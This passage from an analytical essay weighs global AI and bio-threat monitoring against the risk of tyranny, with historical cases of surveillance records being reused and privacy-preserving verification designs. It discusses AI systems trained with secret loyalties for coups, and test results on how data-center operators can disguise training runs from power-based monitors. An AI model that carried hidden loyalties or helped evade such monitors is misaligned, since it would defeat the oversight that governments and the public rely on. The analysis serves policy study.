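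Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* notes that Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. These regimes changed when foreigners defeated them or when new leaders no longer wanted to run them in the old way. Free countries helped with both, because they could fight and they showed new leaders a more successful way to live. A world government would have no free countries outside it. If dictators also lived much longer, or could test possible successors for loyalty, there would be hardly any way out.

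Caplan's estimate depends heavily on world government. He lowers the probability to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one remains. He gives surveillance much less weight. He thinks Orwell's telescreens would make dissidents easier to find but probably wouldn't make a regime last longer, because totalitarian regimes were already very stable while their leaders believed in them.

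Caplan may underrate surveillance on this point. A regime that watched its own officials closely could identify a future reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev long before he reached the top. Still, if Caplan is roughly right, an authority strong enough to make every country install the cameras is a greater danger than the cameras themselves. An inspection treaty between independent states, such as MIRI's draft, would then be much safer than a world state that carried out the same inspections. A superintelligent guardian would be more worrying because it might never need a successor, so if a tyrant gained control of its goals, it could keep the tyranny going after the tyrant died.

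80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk lower, at below 1 percent. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change, and no totalitarian state has come close. There is no good way to choose between this estimate and Caplan's, because no world government has ever existed.

### Fewer people who could refuse

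Past police states needed many accomplices. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 170,000 to 190,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. A global police state with the same share of the population would need roughly 46 million employees and 90 million informers. Bostrom's panopticon might need only about 170,000 officers if AI software reviewed the recordings first.

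Any of these accomplices could leak secrets, work slowly or refuse an order. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces there held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government could not survive on that knowledge alone when its forces would not shoot. AI could replace the analysts and, if it also controlled weapons or robots, the security forces too.

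In a note, Bostrom imagines a ruler with an AI police force that can suppress any resistance and robots that can do everybody's work. Such a ruler could kill a large part of the population without fearing the revolts and economic ruin that would usually follow today. Bostrom adds that the ruler would have less reason to kill, because he would already be secure and very rich. This is only partly reassuring, because people's survival would depend on what suits the ruler.

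*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, makes a similar argument about seizing power in the first place. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that later users don't detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. These scenarios are hypothetical. A guardian would be a tempting target for any of these methods, since whoever captured it would also get its sensors and, in Goertzel's design, its robots.

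Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to audit them for hidden loyalties. If this worked, an AI guardian might be a better safeguard than human officers, since bribes and threats to family would not work on it. But one hidden change to an AI system could affect every copy at once, whereas a tyrant has to win over human officers a few at a time.

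### Harm without a change of regime

Surveillance can do harm even if no tyrant ever takes over. The best evidence on its long-term effects comes from *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), a study of Stasi informers by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch. The share of residents who informed varied greatly between counties, partly because the Stasi's regional offices recruited differently. The paper compares neighboring counties on opposite sides of regional borders, which should otherwise have been fairly similar.

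Years after reunification, people in East German counties that had once had more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less, earned less, and were more often unemployed. A 2015 version of the paper estimated that without the spying, long-term unemployment in East Germany would have been about 1.8 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the total. Other differences between the counties could explain some of these results. The informers also served a state that used what it learned to ruin careers and imprison people, so software that reported only preparations for mass murder might damage trust much less.

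Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20 percent after Snowden's leaks became news in June 2013, and the long-term trend turned downward. Views of comparison articles on other subjects did not fall in a similar way. But page views don't show who stopped reading or why, and public interest in terrorism may have been declining anyway. The study also measured the effect of news about surveillance, which suggests that secret monitoring would have less effect until people found out about it.

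In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched the Chinese government's purchases of facial recognition with more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after protests. They then used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. People protest more on days with good weather, but good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The suppliers also produced about 50% more new software after winning government contracts.

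This method is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. News reports miss some protests, and the authorities may have strengthened other kinds of policing at the same time. The result still matters for premise 6, because protest is one way people remove a bad government, and a system that discourages it makes a tyranny harder to end.

Nobody has studied anything close to total monitoring. Some of its effects could be good, such as the lower crime that Bostrom expects. The evidence from East Germany counts against his hope that people would also trust each other more, though the Stasi wasn't trying to encourage trust.

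### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

If people judge the system by its expected consequences, premise 6 is true only when

*c* × *C* > *t* × *T* + *H*

*c* is how much the system lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be. *t* is how much the system raises the probability of a tyranny, and *T* is how bad the tyranny would be. *H* is the everyday harm the system does in any case, minus everyday benefits such as lower crime.

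The numbers in this example are invented and cover one century. Suppose that *c* is three percentage points, as in the earlier example where other measures had already cut the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people who each lose 40 years, or 48 billion years of life in total. The system would then save 1.44 billion years of life on average.

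Suppose also that the system raises the risk of a worldwide tyranny by two percentage points. The tyranny lasts 100 years and takes away a tenth of the value of life for 8 billion people, equivalent to losing 80 billion years of life. The expected loss is 1.6 billion years, so the system does slightly more harm than good even before counting *H*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected years saved | Expected years lost to tyranny |
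|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| The tyranny lasts 20 years | 1.4 billion | 0.3 billion |
| The tyranny lasts 1,000 years | 1.4 billion | 16 billion |
| There are no other protective measures, so *c* is 12 points | 5.8 billion | 1.6 billion |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 9.6 billion | 1.6 billion |

Even a small everyday harm matters, because it affects everybody and doesn't depend on anything going wrong. If monitoring made life 0.1 percent worse for 8 billion people over the century, the loss would be equivalent to 0.8 billion years, more than half of what the system saves in the original example. A loss of 0.18 percent would cancel the benefit. Existing studies can't measure effects on well-being nearly that precisely, so even the sign of *H* is uncertain.

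The results in the table change most with how long the tyranny lasts and how many people the catastrophe kills. Caplan's question about permanence is therefore important, and the case for monitoring is far stronger against a disease that could kill everyone than against one that meets only Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The last row counts only people alive today. Counting the people who would never be born would give extinction much more weight, but a permanent tyranny would harm future generations too.

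## How later regimes have reused surveillance systems

The fear that somebody worse will inherit a surveillance system comes largely from history. Monitoring data and equipment have been put to new uses in three ways. Occupying powers have inherited the records of defeated countries, new domestic regimes have captured the records of old ones, and governments have gradually found more uses for what they already had. In most known cases, officials had collected the data for ordinary purposes such as paying soldiers or counting residents, and the records were far less revealing than a guardian's would be.

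### The Dutch registers under German occupation

Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept a card on every resident for everyday administration, with details such as name, address and religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the German governor, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone refused, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). Of those who registered, the Germans classed about 140,000 as Jewish. Clerks copied the information onto the population cards and sent the registration forms to The Hague, where officials made two card catalogs of Jews, one for the German agency that selected people for deportation. The German security police didn't want to wait for the catalogs, so they also made towns draw up lists of their Jewish residents. Trains to the death camps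 began running in July 1942.

The list of Jews was therefore new, but the Germans inherited a nearly complete record of who lived where, and officials who were good at keeping it. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* explains that in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, the occupiers left daily business to local officials wherever possible. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who had set up the Dutch population register, also designed an identity card with a photograph and a fingerprint, which the Anne Frank House describes as almost impossible to forge. Officials later stamped a "J" on the cards of Jews. After that, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German site for history teachers, any policeman could easily tell whether a passerby was Jewish.

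In the Netherlands, 27 percent of Jews survived the occupation, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France.

Historians disagree about how much population registers explain the low survival rate of Jews in the Netherlands. J. C. H. Blom thought the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy mattered most, especially its identity cards and almost complete registration of the population. Croes objects that officials registered Jews in the same way throughout the country, yet survival ranged from 20 percent in Drenthe to 56 percent in Zeeland. He concludes that registration made persecution easier but cannot explain the low survival rate.

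This doesn't quite follow, because something that is the same throughout a country can't explain differences within it but can help explain why the whole country did worse than its neighbors. Even in Zeeland, survival was below the Belgian average. But only 35 percent of the Jews of Antwerp survived, a lower share than in six of the eleven Dutch provinces, so a country's registers clearly didn't determine survival on their own.

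Croes puts more weight on the hunt for Jews in hiding. He estimates that at least 28,000 hid in the Netherlands and that the police and bounty hunters caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium about 30,000 hid, and the Germans caught at most 8,240. But if the hunters in the Netherlands had caught people at the Belgian rate, roughly 4,000 more would have lived, raising the survival rate from 27 to about 30 percent. The larger difference is that about 45 percent of Belgium's Jews went into hiding, and about 20 percent did in the Netherlands.

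Good registers and hard-to-forge identity cards may be part of the reason, because they made it harder to live under a false name. But Blom and others also point to the strength of the SS in the Dutch occupation government, the lack of forests to hide in, and the late start of organized resistance. The registers very probably led to more deaths, but nobody knows how many.

In France, a list was not enough to catch everyone on it. The Paris police also had a card file of Jews, and in July 1942 they set out to arrest about 27,000 people from it. They found only about 13,000, partly because word of the raid had leaked.

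### Attempts to destroy the records

On March 27, 1943, members of the Dutch resistance disguised themselves as policemen, entered the Amsterdam population registry, drugged the guards and set off explosives. Sympathetic firefighters added to the damage by using more water than they needed. The attack destroyed about 15 percent of the records, by the usual estimate. The Germans caught and executed twelve of the people involved.

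The attack came too late to prevent most of the harm, because the deportation trains had been running for eight months and the Germans already had their own catalog and the lists from the towns. Later, in April 1944, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central copies of the identity card records, at the resistance's request. The raid killed about 60 people, most of them staff. It destroyed many of the copies, which made forged cards harder to check, but by then most of the deportations were over.

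In April 1946, the Dutch government itself tried to erase the records by telling towns to send in every population card marked with a "J" to be destroyed. But many towns had kept copies of the lists they had made for the Germans. Sixty years later, Croes and a colleague used those lists to trace the fates of more than 126,000 people. The surviving copies helped historians, but they also show how hard it is for even a willing government to erase a register once other offices have copied it.

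### Afghanistan in 2021

The Taliban's return to power is the best-known recent case of a new domestic regime capturing surveillance systems. American forces had collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to identify insurgents, and The Intercept reports that the Pentagon aimed to enroll 80 percent of Afghans. The Afghan government also kept biometric records of its soldiers and police, partly to stop commanders from collecting wages for men who didn't exist.

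In August 2021 the Taliban captured some of the American handheld scanners. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* summarizes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which found that the scanners gave only limited access to the data because most of it was on secure servers elsewhere. The payroll database for the army and police was a greater danger. It held about half a million records, including the names of relatives, and was kept in Afghan ministries that the Taliban now controlled.

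It is less clear how much the Taliban have used these systems. A former officer told an American inspector general that the Taliban take people's fingerprints and bring them to a police station "if there is a match", according to Fox News' *Taliban using fingerprints, gun records to track down Afghans who assisted US*. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch, which identified six biometric and payroll systems of concern, that the Taliban may not have access to all of them. Human Rights Watch also heard that the Taliban had detained several people who had worked for a company that managed one of the systems, to make them help run it. Biometric Update reports that the detainees declined.

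The Taliban have killed and detained former soldiers, but they could have found them through neighbors, informers or gun records instead of biometrics. Nobody has shown how many they found through biometrics, and the refusal of the company's staff may have kept that number down.

An enemy may be able to use such data before it wins the war. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites local reports from 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters stopped buses, scanned the passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. It isn't clear where the Taliban got the data.

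### The American census and Japanese Americans

A government can also turn its own records against its citizens without any change of regime. The law forbade the Census Bureau to release information from the 1940 census that would identify individuals. Anderson and Seltzer, who have studied the bureau's wartime role, quote a memo by the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter dated November 14, 1941, about three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Carter proposed using the census to show where people of Japanese descent lived, "right down to counties".

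After the attack, the bureau went further and supplied figures for individual city blocks in seven states, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. Kenneth Prewitt, a later director of the bureau, told LAist that these figures identified nobody but showed officials which blocks to search. The government did not need names because it wanted to find a whole group.

The Census Bureau later gave out names as well. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that the bureau helped lobby for the Second War Powers Act, which from March 1942 let other agencies use census data for the war. In August 1943, the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., while investigating reported threats to the president, and the bureau supplied names and addresses. The provision expired in 1947.

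During the Second World War, the US government sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to camps. Census data helped the army plan the removal, but it is hard to say whether many people would have escaped internment without it, since the army also ordered everyone of Japanese descent in the affected areas to report.

### Contact tracing and the police

In March 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which other users had been nearby so that officials could trace Covid infections. Ministers said they would use the data only for this purpose. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents had joined, the government told parliament that police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal code and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

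Germany had stronger protections. Many restaurants and bars used an app called Luca to register their guests. The law allowed officials to use the lists only to trace infections, and nobody could decrypt a list unless both the venue and the local health office cooperated. In November 2021 a man in Mainz had a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant. The police persuaded the health office to act as if there had been an infection, and got the details of 21 guests who might have been witnesses. Prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis for this.

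Nobody was persecuted in either case, and many people would want the police to solve a murder. But a guardian's recordings would help solve almost every crime, so its controllers would constantly face similar requests, many of which would seem reasonable.

### American health and tax records in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent cases concern Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that deports people. Since at least 2013, ICE had a policy of not using data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and the government had told patients so. In June 2025, the agency that runs Medicaid began sharing its data with ICE. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) notes that ICE appeared to have access to all information about every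 patient, including citizens. Fortune (2026) reports that an agreement signed in July 2025 covered nearly 80 million people. It also describes ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir that uses Medicaid data to map people whom ICE might deport and rates how likely each address is to be current.

After the Watergate scandal, in which officials used tax information to harass the Nixon administration's enemies, Congress banned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it except under strict conditions. In April 2025 the government signed an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the acting head of the IRS resigned in protest (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

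ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains two problems with the disclosure. The law requires ICE to supply an address for each person it asks about, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The law also allows disclosure only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case, but one ICE employee received all the addresses.

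The main rulings so far are these:

| Date | Records | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2025 | Medicaid | A California judge blocks sharing for the states that sued |
| November 21, 2025 | Tax | A Washington judge stops the IRS from sharing unless it strictly follows the law |
| December 29, 2025 | Medicaid | The California judge lets ICE have basic details, such as addresses, of people in the country unlawfully |
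| February 5, 2026 | Tax | A Massachusetts judge bars ICE from using what it received |
| February 24, 2026 | Tax | A federal appeals court finds the agreement itself probably lawful |
| Late May 2026 | Medicaid | The California judge pauses sharing after ICE receives too much |
| September 3, 2026 | Medicaid | The California judge excludes immigrants with valid visas |
| September 8, 2026 | Tax | The appeals court upholds the November order |

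The Medicaid rulings protect only people in the states that sued. Bangor Daily News (2026) reports that the December ruling put no limits on data from the other 28 states. In the Massachusetts tax case, another appeals court heard the government's challenge on October 7. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that judges worried the government's reasoning could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

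Courts have disagreed about similar programs. A New York judge refused to block the sharing of aid recipients' data with other agencies, including Homeland Security, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. But News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reports that another judge declared that a project to send millions of voters' data to Homeland Security was illegal.

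The government has a serious case. According to *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026), it argues that the tax disclosures are lawful and that the groups challenging them have no right to sue. In the Medicaid case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the interest in immigration enforcement "certainly legitimate" and found that several laws seem to permit agencies to share data for it. The judge initially blocked the sharing because the agencies had reversed a long-standing policy without considering the consequences, including the risk of disrupting Medicaid. Medicaid works less well if immigrants avoid doctors for fear of deportation, and so would a guardian that relied on hospitals to report strange diseases.

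### Data that nobody could take back

The Medicaid case also shows how hard it is to undo a disclosure. In January 2026 ICE received a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE was supposed to delete the file, but had passed it to Palantir. Health officials later sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted that copy, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official conceded that it was difficult to be sure they had found every version. Palantir says it has purged the data.

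This happened under a court order, with more than 20 state attorneys general watching. In the tax case, the IRS had likewise disclosed more than 47,000 addresses before any judge stopped it. A court can forbid an agency to use data it already has, but outsiders may find it very hard to check whether the agency obeys.

### What made the data reusable

All these records were useful to later officials because they showed where to find people, usually by name and address. Most also included a trait those officials cared about, such as religion, ancestry, immigration status or military service. The people who designed the records couldn't know which trait would become dangerous to have. If a guardian recorded everything, its later controllers could search the recordings for any trait that interested them, even if nobody had chosen it in advance.

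| Records | Where they were | Barrier to reuse | Time before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population registers | Town halls, with copies in The Hague | None that bound the occupier | 8 months after the invasion |
| American census | Washington | A law, which Congress overrode | Under 2 years |
| Afghan payroll data | Government ministries | None that bound the Taliban | Unclear |
| TraceTogether | Users' phones, for 25 days | A promise by ministers | Under 10 months |
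| Luca | A central server, encrypted | A law and two keys | About a year |
| Medicaid records | A federal agency | Agency policy | At least 12 years |
| American tax records | A federal agency | A law | 49 years |

Laws seem to have prevented reuse better than promises did, though not reliably. Officials dropped the Medicaid policy without needing a vote in Congress, and a judge eventually accepted part of the change. The tax law gave judges specific requirements to enforce, so they could find that the IRS had broken it. But Congress overrode the census law within months of Pearl Harbor, and no Dutch law could bind the German army.

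Long retention makes these harms worse because a new regime can use only the records that still exist when it takes power. With TraceTogether, the police could get at most 25 days of a person's contacts. Tax and health agencies have to keep records for years to do their work. A guardian would fall somewhere in between. Software that recognizes a weapon as someone assembles it could delete nearly everything else immediately, but software that looks for a pattern of purchases over several months would have to keep everyone's purchases for at least that long.

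Central storage lets a regime seize every record at once, but it also gives defenders a single place to destroy. Administrators keep copies elsewhere to guard against fires and accidents, and such copies also survived the resistance's attack on the Amsterdam registry. Few governments have prepared for the seizure of their records. Welton Chang, a former army intelligence officer, told The Intercept that he didn't think anyone had considered what to do if the enemy captured the scanners in Afghanistan.

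### Watching things and watching people

Systems for monitoring materials can also be repurposed. UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, relied on governments for experts and equipment. From 1996 its inspectors intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections as cover to intercept Iraqi military communications for its own purposes, without the commission's knowledge. The opportunity was tempting because some of the units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein.

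By then the inspectors had left Iraq, just before the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. Iraq didn't let inspectors return for almost four years. The spying scandal wasn't the only reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before the spying became public, but the scandal made Iraq's complaints much more credible. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely to remove weapons that no longer existed.

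The spying helped one government against another and discredited the inspections, but a secret police force can't use a list of fermenters or uranium containers to decide which citizens to arrest. The same should be true of a register of AI chips, because most large clusters belong to companies and their locations reveal nothing about anyone's religion or politics.

A hostile state could use a chip register to choose targets for sabotage, and a new regime could use it to seize a country's most powerful computers and build its own superintelligence. Such a superintelligence might be worse than persecution of a minority. But large data centers are hard to hide anyway, so the register would add less to a tyrant's power than a record of everybody's conversations would.

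MIRI's draft treaty would monitor both chips and people. Besides keeping a chip register, it would interview AI researchers and track where they work, which would produce a list of researchers with their skills and employers. A government that wanted to break the treaty could use that list to choose whom to recruit or threaten. In this respect, the research restrictions would be more dangerous in a later regime's hands than the chip register.

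### How often does this happen?

These cases can't show how likely repurposing is, because historians and journalists write mostly about systems that were abused and rarely about those that weren't. Nearly every country has tax records, a census and some kind of population register, and most of these have probably never been used for persecution. Nobody has worked out what share of all registers later governments abused.

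The cases missing from the historical record include abuses as well as harmless uses, because some abuses stay secret. It took 64 years for evidence to emerge that the Census Bureau had released the names of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. Other disclosures may have left no records.

Good records did not lead to the same outcome in every occupied country. Denmark had population registers when Germany invaded, and in 1943 German police seized the addresses of members of the Jewish community. But more than 95 percent of Denmark's Jews survived, because a German official leaked the plan to arrest them and Danes helped most of them escape to Sweden.

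The earlier comparison between catastrophe and tyranny counted only tyrannies that the surveillance system itself helped to create. But a system can also worsen a tyranny that would have arisen anyway, as Dutch registers did by making the German occupation more deadly. The expected harm from a guardian should therefore include another term, *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of a tyranny that would arise without the system and *D* is how much worse the system would make it.

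Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance of such a tyranny this century, and that inheriting the guardian's records would make it 10 percent worse. If the tyranny would otherwise destroy the equivalent of 80 billion years of life, as in the earlier example, the expected extra loss is 0.4 billion years, more than a quarter of the 1.44 billion the system was supposed to save. The 10 percent could easily be far too low for a system that recorded everything, or too high for one that tracked only chips.

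## Monitoring designs that reveal as little as possible

Later regimes could reuse old records largely because the records contained far more than their original purpose required. Some researchers therefore want monitoring systems that reveal the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. With such a system, a guardian might learn that one laboratory was making a weapon without learning anything about the thousands that weren't.

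Structured transparency is the general name for arranging an information system so that each party learns only the facts it is entitled to. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives familiar examples. A bomb-sniffing dog reacts to explosives in a bag without revealing the other contents, and a secret ballot produces a total without showing how anyone voted.

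Most systems are much less precise. A doorman who checks a customer's age on a driver's license also sees their name and address. Anyone who receives a copy of the data can use it for something else. Appointing an overseer doesn't fully solve this, because the overseer sees the data too.

### The five parts

Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts and illustrate them using the example of a letter. The last column of this table applies those parts to an imagined check on a laboratory's purchases.

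| Part | What it ensures | In a letter | In a check on a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who handle the information can't read it | The envelope | Software searches the purchase records while they stay encrypted |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to reveal | The writer leaves out sensitive details | The result is "no violation", with nothing about the laboratory's products |
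| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | Suppliers sign the records, so the laboratory can't substitute false ones |
| Output verification | Others can check that the processing was correct | The wax seal | An auditor can confirm that the software ran the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | The inspectors and the laboratory must both approve any new test |

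A system can have input privacy without output privacy. Suppose three laboratories want to report their total stock of a dangerous material but not their individual stocks. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and nobody has seen anyone else's figure. But any two laboratories that shared their figures could subtract them from the total to find the third's.

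Privacy also tends to conflict with verification. A tax auditor, for example, normally has to read the accounts. Cryptography can ease this conflict by letting the auditor run agreed tests on encrypted accounts, although computing on encrypted data can be very slow.

### Testing a warhead without looking inside

Under a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead rather than a dummy. The owner couldn't let them look inside, because they might learn how to build one. One solution is a machine that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. But *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) explains that such machines have proved hard to trust. Either side could tamper with the electronics, the owner to get a green light or the inspectors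 to record the design.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the design in the first place. It adapts an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The test works like this:

1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests picking one at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base.
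2. The owner privately prepares a set of neutron detectors for each object. Each detector starts with a count that is high where a real warhead would block many neutrons and low where it would let many through.
3. The inspectors choose the angle of the test, then decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which object, including the reference warhead.
4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts.
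5. Both sides read the totals. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows the same total, apart from random noise.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a real warhead lets through enough neutrons at one spot to add 300 to the detector's count. The owner starts that detector at 700. The inspectors see only the total of about 1,000, which is what they would have seen with no object there, so they don't learn the 300. A dummy that let through enough neutrons to add 400 would produce a total of 1,100, about three standard deviations too high.

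The owner could prepare detectors that match a dummy, but the inspectors might then put them behind the reference warhead. With nine dummies and one reference warhead, and a 10 percent chance that any mismatch goes unnoticed, this trick would succeed at most 19 percent of the time. A second round with new random choices would reduce that to about 4 percent. Cheating is also risky for the owner because a mismatch produces uneven totals, which can reveal part of the design.

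Philippe and colleagues tested the main steps with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. An object identical to the reference gave the same total everywhere, within the expected noise. Three of four altered objects were obviously different. The fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a borderline result, because noise alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3 percent of the time. More measurements would probably have settled it.

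The experiment is a good demonstration, but not a finished inspection system. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The test also shows only that objects match the reference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls it an open question how to prove that the reference is genuine. A state could also pass every test while keeping other warheads elsewhere.

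### Screening DNA without reading the order

Companies that make DNA need to know whether an order matches a dangerous sequence, but the order may be a trade secret. The list of dangerous sequences may also need to be secret, because it could show an attacker what to make. SecureDNA, a free screening system, keeps both secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

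Simply scrambling the sequences with a public formula wouldn't be enough, because anyone could scramble millions of guesses and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key, which neither the DNA company nor the database of hazards has:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to separate key servers.
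3. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised piece, which they can't read.
4. The company's software removes the disguise. This leaves a code that it couldn't have computed alone and that doesn't reveal the key.
5. The software sends the codes to the database, which contains codes made in the same way from dangerous sequences.
6. The database looks for exact matches and accepts the order, raises an alert, or denies it. It also signs a dated record of which version of the list it used.

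Ordinary arithmetic shows how the company can remove its disguise after the server has applied a secret key. Suppose the piece is the number 3, the company disguises it by squaring it, and the server applies its key by raising what it receives to the fifth power. The company sends 9. The server returns 9 to the fifth power, which is 59,049, and the company takes the square root to get 243. That is 3 to the fifth power, although the server never received the 3. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backward from the numbers exchanged.

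Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. More than 99 percent of the sequences passed, and the system would have denied 0.41 percent of the genes. Every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so none was denied through random error. Many of the customers who ordered these genes presumably had good reasons. A laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus can attach a digital certificate from its biosafety officer to its order, and the system then lets the order through.

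The system still reveals to the database how long each order is and which hidden entry it matched, if any. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) also found structural weaknesses in how the system's parts confirm each other's identity. Screening can't stop a company that doesn't use it, and Baum and colleagues expect AI-designed proteins to make it gradually less effective. Still, this is the most mature design considered here, because it runs quickly and cheaply on real orders.

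By design, nobody has to know the whole list of hazards, and scientists can add a new threat without revealing it to the people who run the system. In the tested version, every entry was already public. If the operators begin adding secret entries, the secrecy that protects the list from attackers will also make it hard to check that everything on it is dangerous.

### Checking declared data centers

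For AI, structured transparency would help mainly at data centers that inspectors already know about. Finding undeclared ones depends on chip records and intelligence gathering. At a declared site, a treaty might allow inference (running a finished model to answer users) but forbid training new models. Inspectors would need to distinguish inference from training without seeing the company's models or its customers' messages.

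Monitors might detect large training runs by measuring electricity. In these runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular rhythm, because requests arrive at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that can follow the rhythm even as its speed drifts. The method needs only a meter on the site's power supply that takes at least two readings a second.

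When the operator made no effort to hide, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues also combined evidence over time, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent per day.

They then tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one worked well. Its most effective form hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In small experiments, training with the disguise took 93 percent more computing power to produce an equally good model, and another form took 267 percent more.

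Those odds would probably deter many companies, but they are less impressive by the standard of premise 3. If ten operators used the best disguise, the chance of catching all of them within a day would be about 25 percent. Waiting longer wouldn't necessarily help, because in about one disguised run in eight the evidence didn't grow over time. The study used simulated power data, and other equipment can produce a similar rhythm.

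Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements of the current drawn by a chip rather than a whole data center. Software learned the current patterns of idling and inference, then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The software can also fail without warning if the operator was secretly training a model while the software was learning the patterns of permitted work.

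A power meter reveals far less than a copy of the company's data, but Trask and colleagues note that detailed readings from a household meter can show when people are home and even which television channel they are watching.

### Sampling the work and reporting the totals

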